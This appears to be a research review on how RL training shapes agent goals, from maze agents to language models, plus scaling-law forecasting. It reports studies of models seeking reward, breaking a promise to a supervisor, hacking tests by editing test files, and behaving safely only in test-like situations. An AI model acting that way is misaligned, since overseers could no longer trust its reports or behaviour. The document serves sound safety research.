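The team had already run the agent with cheese anywhere in the maze when they asked for predictions, but they published the results only afterwards. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate, so that the agent has to choose, it reached the cheese in 69.1% of cases. The respondents had therefore foreseen the general pattern, that the agent is drawn to both the corner and the cheese. None of the public answers gave an overall rate that could be compared with the 69.1%.

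The team concluded that the network has several goals that depend on the context. Only respondent B had thought this the most likely answer. But the conclusion was a matter of interpretation, and the people who judged it had a theory that favoured it. Turner's shard theory holds that a trained agent contains several learned influences, called shards, each stronger in situations like those where it earned reward.

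Five respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 40% that changing at most 0.01% of the network's activations (the numbers it calculates for each image) would be enough to send the agent to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found that changing just one of 32,768 activations halfway through the network often redirected the agent. The method worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and the paper did not report whether it met the 75% standard.

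### Predicting the choice from distances

The team also tested how well simple features of a maze predict the agent's choice. They used logistic regression, which gives the probability of reaching the cheese as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\cdots)}}$$

Each $x$ is a feature and each $b$ is a number fitted to the data. A negative $b$ means the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when the feature is larger. Fitted on 8,000 mazes with four distances as features, the regression correctly predicted the outcome in 83.3% of 2,000 new mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 69.1% of them, so the regression removed nearly half of the errors.

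The table gives the fitted numbers, along with those from a later analysis by Grietzer.

| Distance | First analysis | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −2.79 | −1.41 |
| Fork to cheese, walking | −1.08 | −0.58 |
| Fork to cheese, straight line | −0.62 | −0.52 |
| Fork to top-right 5×5 area, straight line | +1.33 | Dropped |

Someone reasoning from the reward alone would have predicted that the agent always goes to the cheese, since the corner gives nothing. Discounting hardly changes this. At γ = 0.999, the setting Langosco and colleagues list, 50 extra steps lower the value of the cheese by only 5%. Even if the agent treated the corner as a second reward, only the number of steps to each should matter. In the first analysis, however, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese had an effect of its own, as Turner had expected from shard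 theory.

The last row surprised the team. They had expected the agent to go for the cheese more often at forks near the training area, which are more like the situations it was trained in, but the regression coefficient had the opposite sign. One respondent, who had estimated the effect of each distance, gave the team's expectation a probability of only 40%. The same person gave 70% to 90% to the other three effects in the table, all of which matched the regression in direction.

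### What the later analysis kept

The effects of the distances in the table are hard to separate because the distances tend to rise and fall together. The walking and straight-line distances from the fork to the cheese, for example, had a correlation of 0.886. With features this correlated, a regression coefficient can have a misleading size or even the wrong sign. Grietzer therefore refitted the regression many times with different combinations of features, using 5,239 mazes with a fork, and checked which coefficients kept the same sign.

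The distance from the cheese to the top-right square and the walking distance from the fork to the cheese both had robust effects on the agent's choice. Grietzer's team also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the walk without changing the straight-line distances, and this reliably made the agent less likely to turn towards the cheese. The effects were fairly smooth, without the sharp limit that one respondent had predicted.

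Grietzer treated the distance from the fork to the training area as a statistical artefact and dropped it. It did not help predict the choice on its own, and it helped alongside other features only when its sign reversed. The respondent who had doubted the team's expectation was right about the first result, but that result was probably not a real effect.

The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is the result that most clearly contradicts reasoning from discounted reward, but it is also the least certain, because the evidence for it is weak. A regression on the three remaining features predicted 82.4% of choices, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese" in this set of mazes. Without straight-line distance, it still predicted 81.7%, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs leaving that feature out made no difference. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression on 13 agents trained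 with cheese areas of different sizes. A longer walk to the cheese made all 13 agents less likely to reach it. A longer straight-line distance did so for nine, had no effect on three and had the opposite effect on one.

The regression can predict an agent's choices in new mazes only after being fitted to thousands of that agent's recorded choices, so it could not have been fitted before training.

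### One goal or several

Mini and colleagues looked inside the network for further evidence that the agent has several goals. They found eleven channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, that track where the cheese is. In 200 mazes, they replaced these activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore represents the cheese's position and uses it, even though the agent often goes to the corner.

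A single, more complicated goal might also explain this behaviour. Grietzer suggested that the agent might gain value on every step for being near the top-right corner, and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese. It would discount later gains and would not know that the cheese ends the game. Grietzer doubted that this would match the detailed data but had not tested it. The features that predict the agent's choices do not show which description is right.

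In the discussion below Grietzer's analysis, one commenter argued that the agent was too weak to support general conclusions, and that better agents would behave more as if they were simply looking for the cheese. The commenter suggested training DreamerV3, an algorithm that also learns a model of its environment, on the same mazes. They gave even odds that it would reach the cheese in over 90% of test mazes, and about a 20% chance that it would do so in over 99%. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. Neither reported running the test.

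Turner replied that the network was already strong enough for its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so did a network with a quarter as many channels per layer. The commenter also predicted that a small change in training, such as sometimes placing the cheese at the bottom right, would produce an agent that pursued the cheese almost exclusively. Turner thought many small changes would not be enough, because even an agent trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 area sometimes went to the corner.

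A stronger algorithm would not necessarily help, because an agent that heads for the top right and then looks for the cheese does almost as well in the training mazes as one that seeks the cheese from the start. A better optimiser could exploit that small difference, but CoinRun's training levels have no such difference to exploit.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes precise the argument that an agent can learn an unintended goal when few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that the two goals call for different behaviour on a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the unintended goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so it loses at most α on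 average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with such an agent.

Their remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's own. If 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner, an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 of return on average. A program that selects high-regret levels can show the agent mostly those levels, which makes its average loss in training large. They proved that an agent within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of the available levels.

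In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, standard training failed until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all succeeded at 1%, and some at even lower percentages. In another task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, standard training needed only about 1% of the levels to have the cheese elsewhere. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

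The method can fail when regret is hard to estimate. In a third task, the agent collected keys and was rewarded for opening chests. Chests were plentiful in most training levels and scarce in the rest. One regret-based method did worse than standard training because it used the best result so far as its estimate of the best possible return, and agents rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests. A version that calculated the best return exactly succeeded in all three tasks whenever any training levels separated the goals.

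A designer who uses this method does not have to know which unintended goal to look for, but the level generator must be able to produce levels that separate the goals, and the reward must be correct in those levels. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that continued to learn without any reward information in levels where the coin was elsewhere, and learned to go to the coin.

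### Predicting preferences from the training history

Some policies are simple enough to read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that leads to an action. One agent was trained on a grid where the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. Anyone reading its tree could see, without designing test levels, that it had not learned to seek the goal.

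Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use agents' training history alone to predict what they would pursue. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them to reach a second object. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

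The agents' preferences were orderly, although training had never required them to choose between two objects. Brown and Young modelled each agent's choices by giving every object a score and assuming that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

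Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had seen with the yellow gem. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. If the two goals shared a colour or shape, that feature became more important to the agent, and it learned less about the new feature. Swapping the order of the stages could therefore change what the agent ended up pursuing, and someone who looked only at the final reward would have missed this.

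To predict these preferences, Brown and Young replace the neural network with a few numbers that represent how much the agent values each feature. They simulate how these numbers would change during training if each step moved them towards higher reward, then calculate the agent's choices from the result. The method predicted preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence not used to fit it. However, it still has to be fitted to the observed behaviour of similar trained agents, and so far it covers only objects in small mazes.

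## Language models: different reasons behind the same rewarded behaviour

The CoinRun agents could have learned either of two goals, because both earned the same reward in every training level. Similarly, a language model may do what its developers want because it aims to help the user, or because it expects that behaviour to score well. Its later behaviour can depend on which reason it learned.

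### What a grader can and cannot reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model is the agent, its answer is the action, and the reward comes from a grader, an automatic process that scores the answer. Some graders run tests on the model's code, and others are themselves language models. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times, then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

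A grader that scores only the answers gives identical answers the same score, whatever led to them. Suppose a model could pass a coding test by tampering with it but solves the problem properly instead. It may have done so to help the user, or because it expected the grader to detect tampering. The reward is the same either way, so training cannot favour one reason over the other. The model's written reasoning sometimes reveals the reason, but a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down.

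*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the CoastRunners boat as an example of hacking without reward-seeking, because the boat had no concept of a reward model. A language model that avoids tampering only because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking without hacking.

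### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed accordingly. They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test. One model, for example, reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

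They instead trained the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that present a false claim as fact. Some described a grader that gives higher scores to Python code with list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, than to code with explicit loops. The documents never showed an AI model acting on such a claim, so the model had no example of that behaviour to imitate.

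Teaching a model only one belief would leave the result ambiguous, because a model that switches to comprehensions may be seeking reward or may have inferred that users like them too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted comprehensions after learning that EU law preferred them, because it concluded that the leadership must support the law.

Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader, $G$, against another authority, $D$. One copy of the model learned that $G$ rewards a feature $f$ and that $D$ wants its opposite, $\neg f$. Another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers with the feature, the gap is

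$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero does not prove that the model ignores its grader, because the gap would also be zero if the two authorities influenced the model equally.

A feature that already appears in 98% of answers has little room to rise. The researchers therefore compared log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, when averaging over features. On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99.5% counts about as much as one from 50% to 80%.

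### The gap during one training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. The experiment used 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of coding style and two directions.

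The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and with mixed evidence on two of the four main task sets.

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the same two preferences with the grader and the leadership swapped. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

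| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

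Someone who tested only the copy with the 9% rate might have concluded that the late checkpoint was honest. That conclusion would have been a poor guide to how it behaves under a grader that rewards finished tasks.

### Checking the measurement

Nobody knows o3's motives, so Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models with known training. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right authority for all three. On the other three task sets, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader.

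They also tested two models that the AI safety group Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards by editing test files to pass coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the model based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss-120b model took up the hacking more strongly. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks, so training on one kind of cheating seems to have made these models respond more to graders in general.

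The method cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both models would show the same gap while the grader is present, but they could behave very differently once it is gone.

The size of a gap can also depend on the documents. If those about the grader happen to be more convincing than those about users, the gap will be too large. But this would not explain why the gap grows from one checkpoint to the next when all of them learned from the same documents. Later checkpoints might absorb documents better, but then the gaps between the other authorities would probably have grown too.

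All the evidence for a rise during training comes from one run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the fine-tuning may not have worked well enough to reveal it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

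### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner, who helped run the maze prediction exercise, argued in 2022 that agents trained by policy-gradient methods will generally not make reward their main goal. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations are probably about rubbish and bins. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the agent already has them and they influence what it does.

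Turner argues that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as reaching a goal. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it did not produce animals that care mainly about doing so.

Turner acknowledged in 2025 that language models weaken one step of this argument. Pretraining can give a model thoughts about reward, which reinforcement learning may then strengthen. In tests designed to bring out such thoughts, the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

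These measurements show that beliefs about reward can affect what a model does, but not that reward is its main goal. By Turner's definition, a reward optimiser would reliably rather get the reward without completing the task than complete the task without the reward. The promise test comes close to showing this, because the late checkpoint usually left the task unfinished when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. But this shows only that the grader's preference decided the model's choice between two things it might value anyway. A more direct example comes from a transcript in which a user asked for an odd number, stray text revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

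### When reward-seeking might arise

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, uses a toy model to study when training would make reward-seeking common. It builds on the behavioural selection model, in which training makes cognitive patterns more common if they go along with high reward. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions".

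In the toy model, every attempt at a task either involves seeking reward or does not. Let $p$ be the probability that it does, $s$ the average reward when it does, and $\ell$ the average reward when the model relies on local skill, meaning habits that work in that environment. The overall average is

$$\bar r = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

Training raises $p$ whenever $s$ is larger than $\ell$. It also improves $s$ and $\ell$, each in proportion to how often the model uses the corresponding approach. Progress in one environment can partly carry over to others.

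In a single environment, reward-seeking can win out over local skill either by earning more reward from the start, with local skill improving too slowly to catch up, or by starting no better but improving much faster.

When a model trains on many environments, which behaviour wins also depends on how well each one transfers between them. *Physics of RL* considers a case where reward-seeking earns more at first and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer. In this case, the rarer reward-seeking is before training, the more environments it needs to win. The boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of these two quantities.

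A rough calculation shows why. As in the three-action model, the push towards an approach is proportional to how often the agent tries it. If $N$ environments all push in the same direction and $p$ is small, $p$ grows at a rate of about $N p^2 (s-\ell)$. Starting from $p_0$, it takes off after a time of about $1/(N p_0\, g)$, where $g$ is the average lead of $s$ over $\ell$. Local skill catches up after some time $T$, which does not depend on $N$ because local skills do not transfer. Reward-seeking therefore wins if

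$$N \ >\ \frac{1}{p_0\, g\, T}$$

so the number of environments needed is inversely proportional to $p_0$, which gives a straight line on logarithmic scales. If 10 environments are enough when the starting probability is 1%, about 100 are needed at 0.1% and about 1,000 at 0.01%.

The boundary behaved similarly in simulations with up to 10,000 environments, where both the starting values and the amount of transfer varied. But the toy model assumes that improving at a task in one way never helps with the other way, which *Physics of RL* calls unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that the model also ignores how hard each skill is to learn. If reward-seeking works only on top of local skill, learning it may not be worthwhile. The commenter also noted that arithmetic carries over to many tasks without being reward-seeking, so varied training could favour useful general skills just as much.

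To apply the boundary to a real model, a developer would need to know $p_0$, the lead in reward and the amount of transfer. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring these in small language models built for the purpose, then checking whether training follows the predicted curves.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers also predict that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, even when total compute stays the same. In the toy model, by contrast, each added environment also adds training. Their checks on several models and training set-ups support the framework's account of how traits change, but do not by themselves show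 that varied training made a large commercial model such as o3 seek reward.

### The mix of motives before training

Even when two motives earn exactly the same reward, their starting probabilities can affect how the agent behaves in new situations. Geodesic extended its three-action model to an agent with an aligned and a misaligned motive that lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. In simulated runs with different starting shares of the two motives, the agent behaved identically throughout training, but it behaved well in new situations only in the run that started with more of the aligned motive. Geodesic also suggests that if a scheming motive sometimes leads the agent to misbehave during training, and so earns slightly less reward, the honest motive may overtake it even from a much smaller starting share.

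Barzdukas and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on equal numbers of answers from two invented characters, Alice and Bob, so that the starting mix was known. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" correctly and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B". Bob does the opposite. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time.

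They then used reinforcement learning on questions with the A label only. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions with the B label, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. Training on the B label instead led the model to answer as Bob and ruined its accuracy with the A label. Training had changed which character the model expressed without removing its ability to answer.

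In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks labelled 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still performed poorly on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027. A developer who kept training on the latest tasks would always have had a model that performed poorly on the next year's. Barzdukas and colleagues designed their models to fail in this way, so the experiments show that this failure can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

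Chance can also affect behaviour when the reward leaves much of it undetermined. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a small language model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, for each answer. Most of the prompts were about the model itself. The 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, apart from two ways of asking for the reward, yet each ended with a somewhat different personality. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one became a "Party loyalist", and another praised its own answers as complete and well structured.

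### Loopholes and hidden preferences in the grader

The training environment also affects what a model learns. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. The loopholes let a model gain reward by appearing safe only in test-like situations, overstating its confidence in its answers, copying text to satisfy an automatic measure, or changing an exposed score. Models often learned to use them without being told to. Their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved, so a developer who tracked only ordinary performance would have missed the change.

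The exploits transferred to other tasks in limited ways. A model with a strong general habit of seeking reward would probably look for loopholes everywhere, so much of what these models learned may have been specific to each environment. Other models learned the exploits when they trained on a cheating model's answers. In several cases, the exploits were harder to remove from models that had learned them by reinforcement learning than from models that had copied them from another model's answers.

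A grader can influence a model even when the grading has no noticeable loophole. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a small language model, the student, wrote lists of invented syllables or plain numbers, and another language model, the judge, scored them. Kim and Choi had given the judge a preference for one animal, such as elephants, but the student received only the scores. They compared each run with one that started from the same student but used a judge with a preference for a different animal.

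Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, judge, kind of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student's lists broke the rules too often. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's own preference moved measurably towards its judge's animal. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the ratio between the probabilities of naming the two animals by about 7%, and in several cases the student's choices in direct answers hardly changed. The effect disappeared when Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' scores.

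The preference travelled through small biases in the scores. Judges tended to favour syllables that shared letters with their animal's name, and different animals made them favour larger or smaller numbers. For a list $c$, let $d(c)$ be the difference the judge's animal makes to its score, and $k(c)$ how much the list's probability rises as the student comes to prefer that animal. One training step then shifts the student's preference in proportion to

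$$\text{Cov}\big(d(c),\,k(c)\big)$$

The student's preference shifts towards the judge's animal if the judge gives extra points to lists that the student becomes more likely to write as it comes to prefer that animal. Extra points for unrelated lists don't have this effect. This would explain why Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges built on a different family of models, even though those judges were biased too.

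The same process passed on traits that matter more than a favourite animal. Judges with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers moved the student's answers in that direction. Kim and Choi could partly anticipate where this would happen by measuring $d$ and $k$ on the student's lists before training. But in one of the animal experiments, the judges' scores showed no bias beyond chance at the start. A bias emerged as the student's lists changed, and the student still acquired the preference.

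## Predicting large runs and trained agents from smaller runs and simulation

The toy models of reward-seeking depend on starting probabilities that nobody has measured in a large commercial model. Other forecasts need only results that developers can record, and researchers have checked several of these forecasts against later runs. Some extrapolate from small training runs to a larger one, nearly always to predict a score. Others predict the next few actions of an already trained agent.

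### Why game scores are hard to extrapolate

A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers train it with more computation. The relationship is roughly a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so developers can fit the line to small runs and extend it to estimate the error of larger ones.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) explains why game scores may not follow such a line. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points but not much more to average 15 or 20, so its score can jump while its skill grows steadily.

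Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with a measure they call intrinsic performance, the least computation that a network of any size needs to reach that score. They trained networks of many sizes on three games with computer-generated levels (StarPilot, CoinRun and FruitBot), a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a task of recognising handwritten digits. Intrinsic performance $I$ fitted the formula

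$$\left(\frac{1}{I}\right)^{b} = \left(\frac{k_1}{N}\right)^{a_1} + \left(\frac{k_2}{E}\right)^{a_2}$$

where $N$ is the number of network parameters, $E$ is the number of steps of experience, and the other symbols are fitted constants. It follows that the best network size is proportional to a power of the available computation. For Dota 2 the exponent was about 0.76, so with ten times the computation a designer would do best to make the network 5.8 times larger and train it on 1.7 times as much experience. For the three games with generated levels, the exponent was between about 0.40 and 0.65. Whether a game was in its easy or hard mode had no obvious effect on the exponents.

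These exponents are uncertain, partly because the researchers used snapshots from single runs instead of training a separate run for each amount of computation. Intrinsic performance cannot be used to forecast a score, because the best agent trained with a given amount of computation has, by definition, an intrinsic performance equal to that amount, whether it scores 12 points or 30.

### Fitting a line and checking it on a larger run

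In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used Elo ratings, a measure of relative strength used in chess, to forecast performance itself. They trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of exploring, fighting and descending through levels. Each pair of agents then competed on 1,024 reserved levels. The agent with the higher score won the level, and a tie counted as half a win for each. They converted the win rates into ratings, with a randomly acting agent at zero.

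The researchers first looked for the best batch size and learning rate at several small amounts of computation and fitted a power law to each. To check the laws, they fitted them to runs of up to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations and tested them at 10¹⁷. The predicted settings gave an average score of 32.0 in StarPilot, compared with 32.3 for the best combination they tried, and 63.5 in Craftax, compared with 64.8.

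Using settings predicted in this way, they then trained networks of several sizes at five amounts of computation between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations, with ten seeds each. For each amount, they fitted a parabola to the ratings of the different sizes and took its peak as the best achievable rating. Finally, they drew a straight line through the five peaks. For StarPilot, with $C$ operations, the line was

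$$\text{rating} = 240.97\,\log_{10} C - 3186$$

Each tenfold increase in computation should therefore add 241 points. The line gives 240.97 × 18 − 3186, or about 1,151, at 10¹⁸ operations and about 1,392 at 10¹⁹. The last column below expresses the error as a win rate, which is the share of levels that an agent with the predicted rating would win against one with the actual rating. A perfect forecast would give 50%.

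| Game | Operations | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,151 | 1,111 | 56% |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 | 44% |
| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,392 | 1,312 | 61% |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 | 61% |

These are fairly good forecasts for runs 10 and 100 times as large as any used in the fit. But both forecasts at 10¹⁹ are about 80 points too high. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added 98 points, less than half the 224 the line predicts. Performance may have begun to level off, or the predicted settings may no longer have been the best. The researchers tried only one configuration per game at that scale, so it is unclear which.

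Lines fitted to the average score did worse. In StarPilot the line fitted the small runs well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs. Ratings are easier to predict but less informative, because they only compare agents with one another. A designer cannot learn from a rating of 2,186 how far an agent gets in Craftax or how it plays.

A smooth line fitted to agents' ratings can also hide a change of behaviour. In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agents were switching skills. The agents first learned to fight enemies, which is easy and earns reward. They then learned to find the entrance to the dungeon and stopped fighting for a while, because the entrance on the first level is open even if the agent hasn't beaten anyone. An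 agent that replaces one skill with another does not need a larger network, and a smaller network gets more experience from the same computation. Records of what the agents achieved support this explanation.

### Which settings can be predicted

In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) studied three algorithms that learn Q-values, including SAC, on 12 simulated robot and control tasks. Many researchers considered such methods too erratic to extrapolate. The team mainly varied the updates-to-data ratio σ, the number of network updates per step of experience. A high σ gets more learning out of each step, but the network can overfit to old experience and become less able to learn from new targets.

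The experience an agent needs to reach a given score fell predictably as σ rose. On the four OpenAI Gym robots, which include HalfCheetah and Ant, the fitted formula was

$$D = D_{\min}\left(1 + \left(\frac{\sigma}{4.02}\right)^{-0.69}\right)$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the least experience that could ever be enough. At σ = 1 the agent needs 3.6 times this minimum, and at σ = 8 it needs 1.6 times. The higher ratio therefore saves 55% of the experience. It also costs about 1.8 times as much computation, even with the smaller batches that work best at high σ.

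The best batch size and learning rate also followed power laws in σ. On a second group of tasks, doubling σ lowered the best batch size by about 28% and the best learning rate by about 16%. Settings predicted from these laws worked better than settings tuned at one value of σ and reused at others, especially when σ was high. The researchers show most of their extrapolations as graphs, without an overall error figure.

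The predictions carry over between ratios on the same task but not between tasks, so each task needs its own starting value, found by a search. At σ = 1, for example, the fitted learning rate for HalfCheetah is about 14 times the one for Ant. Rybkin and colleagues also replaced each learning curve with the closest curve that never falls. This is reasonable for predicting how soon an agent will first reach a score, but it removes any sign that the agent might get worse afterwards.

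### A forecast for a language model

The largest published test is on language models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on training models to solve maths problems. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so they fitted an S-shaped curve that levels off:

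$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645, and a curve fitted to the whole run gave 0.655. The difference is within the 0.02 margin that the researchers estimated from three repeated runs of a smaller version. They also extended the training of a larger model from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, and its pass rate again followed the forecast.

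The longest test left little room for a large forecasting error unless training broke down. With the fitted constants $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,909 hours and $B$ = 1.70, the model had made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 hours and would have made 98% after 100,000. The pass rate was therefore forecast to rise by at most 3 percentage points in the second half. The test did confirm that training stayed stable and that the pass rate levelled off.

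The choice of curve was a bigger risk. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. When Khatri and colleagues left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645.

The curves also help in choosing settings, since a setting that looks better early on can have a lower ceiling. The model learned faster at first with small batches, but its fitted ceiling was 0.605 with a batch size of 512 and 0.645 with 2,048. Most other settings changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling more than the ceiling itself. Numerical precision was an exception in an early version of the training method, where calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The same change made little difference in the final version for the same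 model.

This kind of forecast works only for stable training. One common method, based on GRPO, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of answers reached the length limit and were cut off. The fitted curve can only rise, so it cannot represent such a collapse. The share of cut-off answers was a better warning, because training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of answers were cut off.

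A pass rate also doesn't show how a model gets its answers. Of two models with the same forecast pass rate, one could solve the problems while the other exploits a weakness in the program that checks the answers.

### When more training lowers the true reward

Some curves do include a fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models trained on a proxy reward learned from comparisons between answers. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward, which they call the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on most of them.

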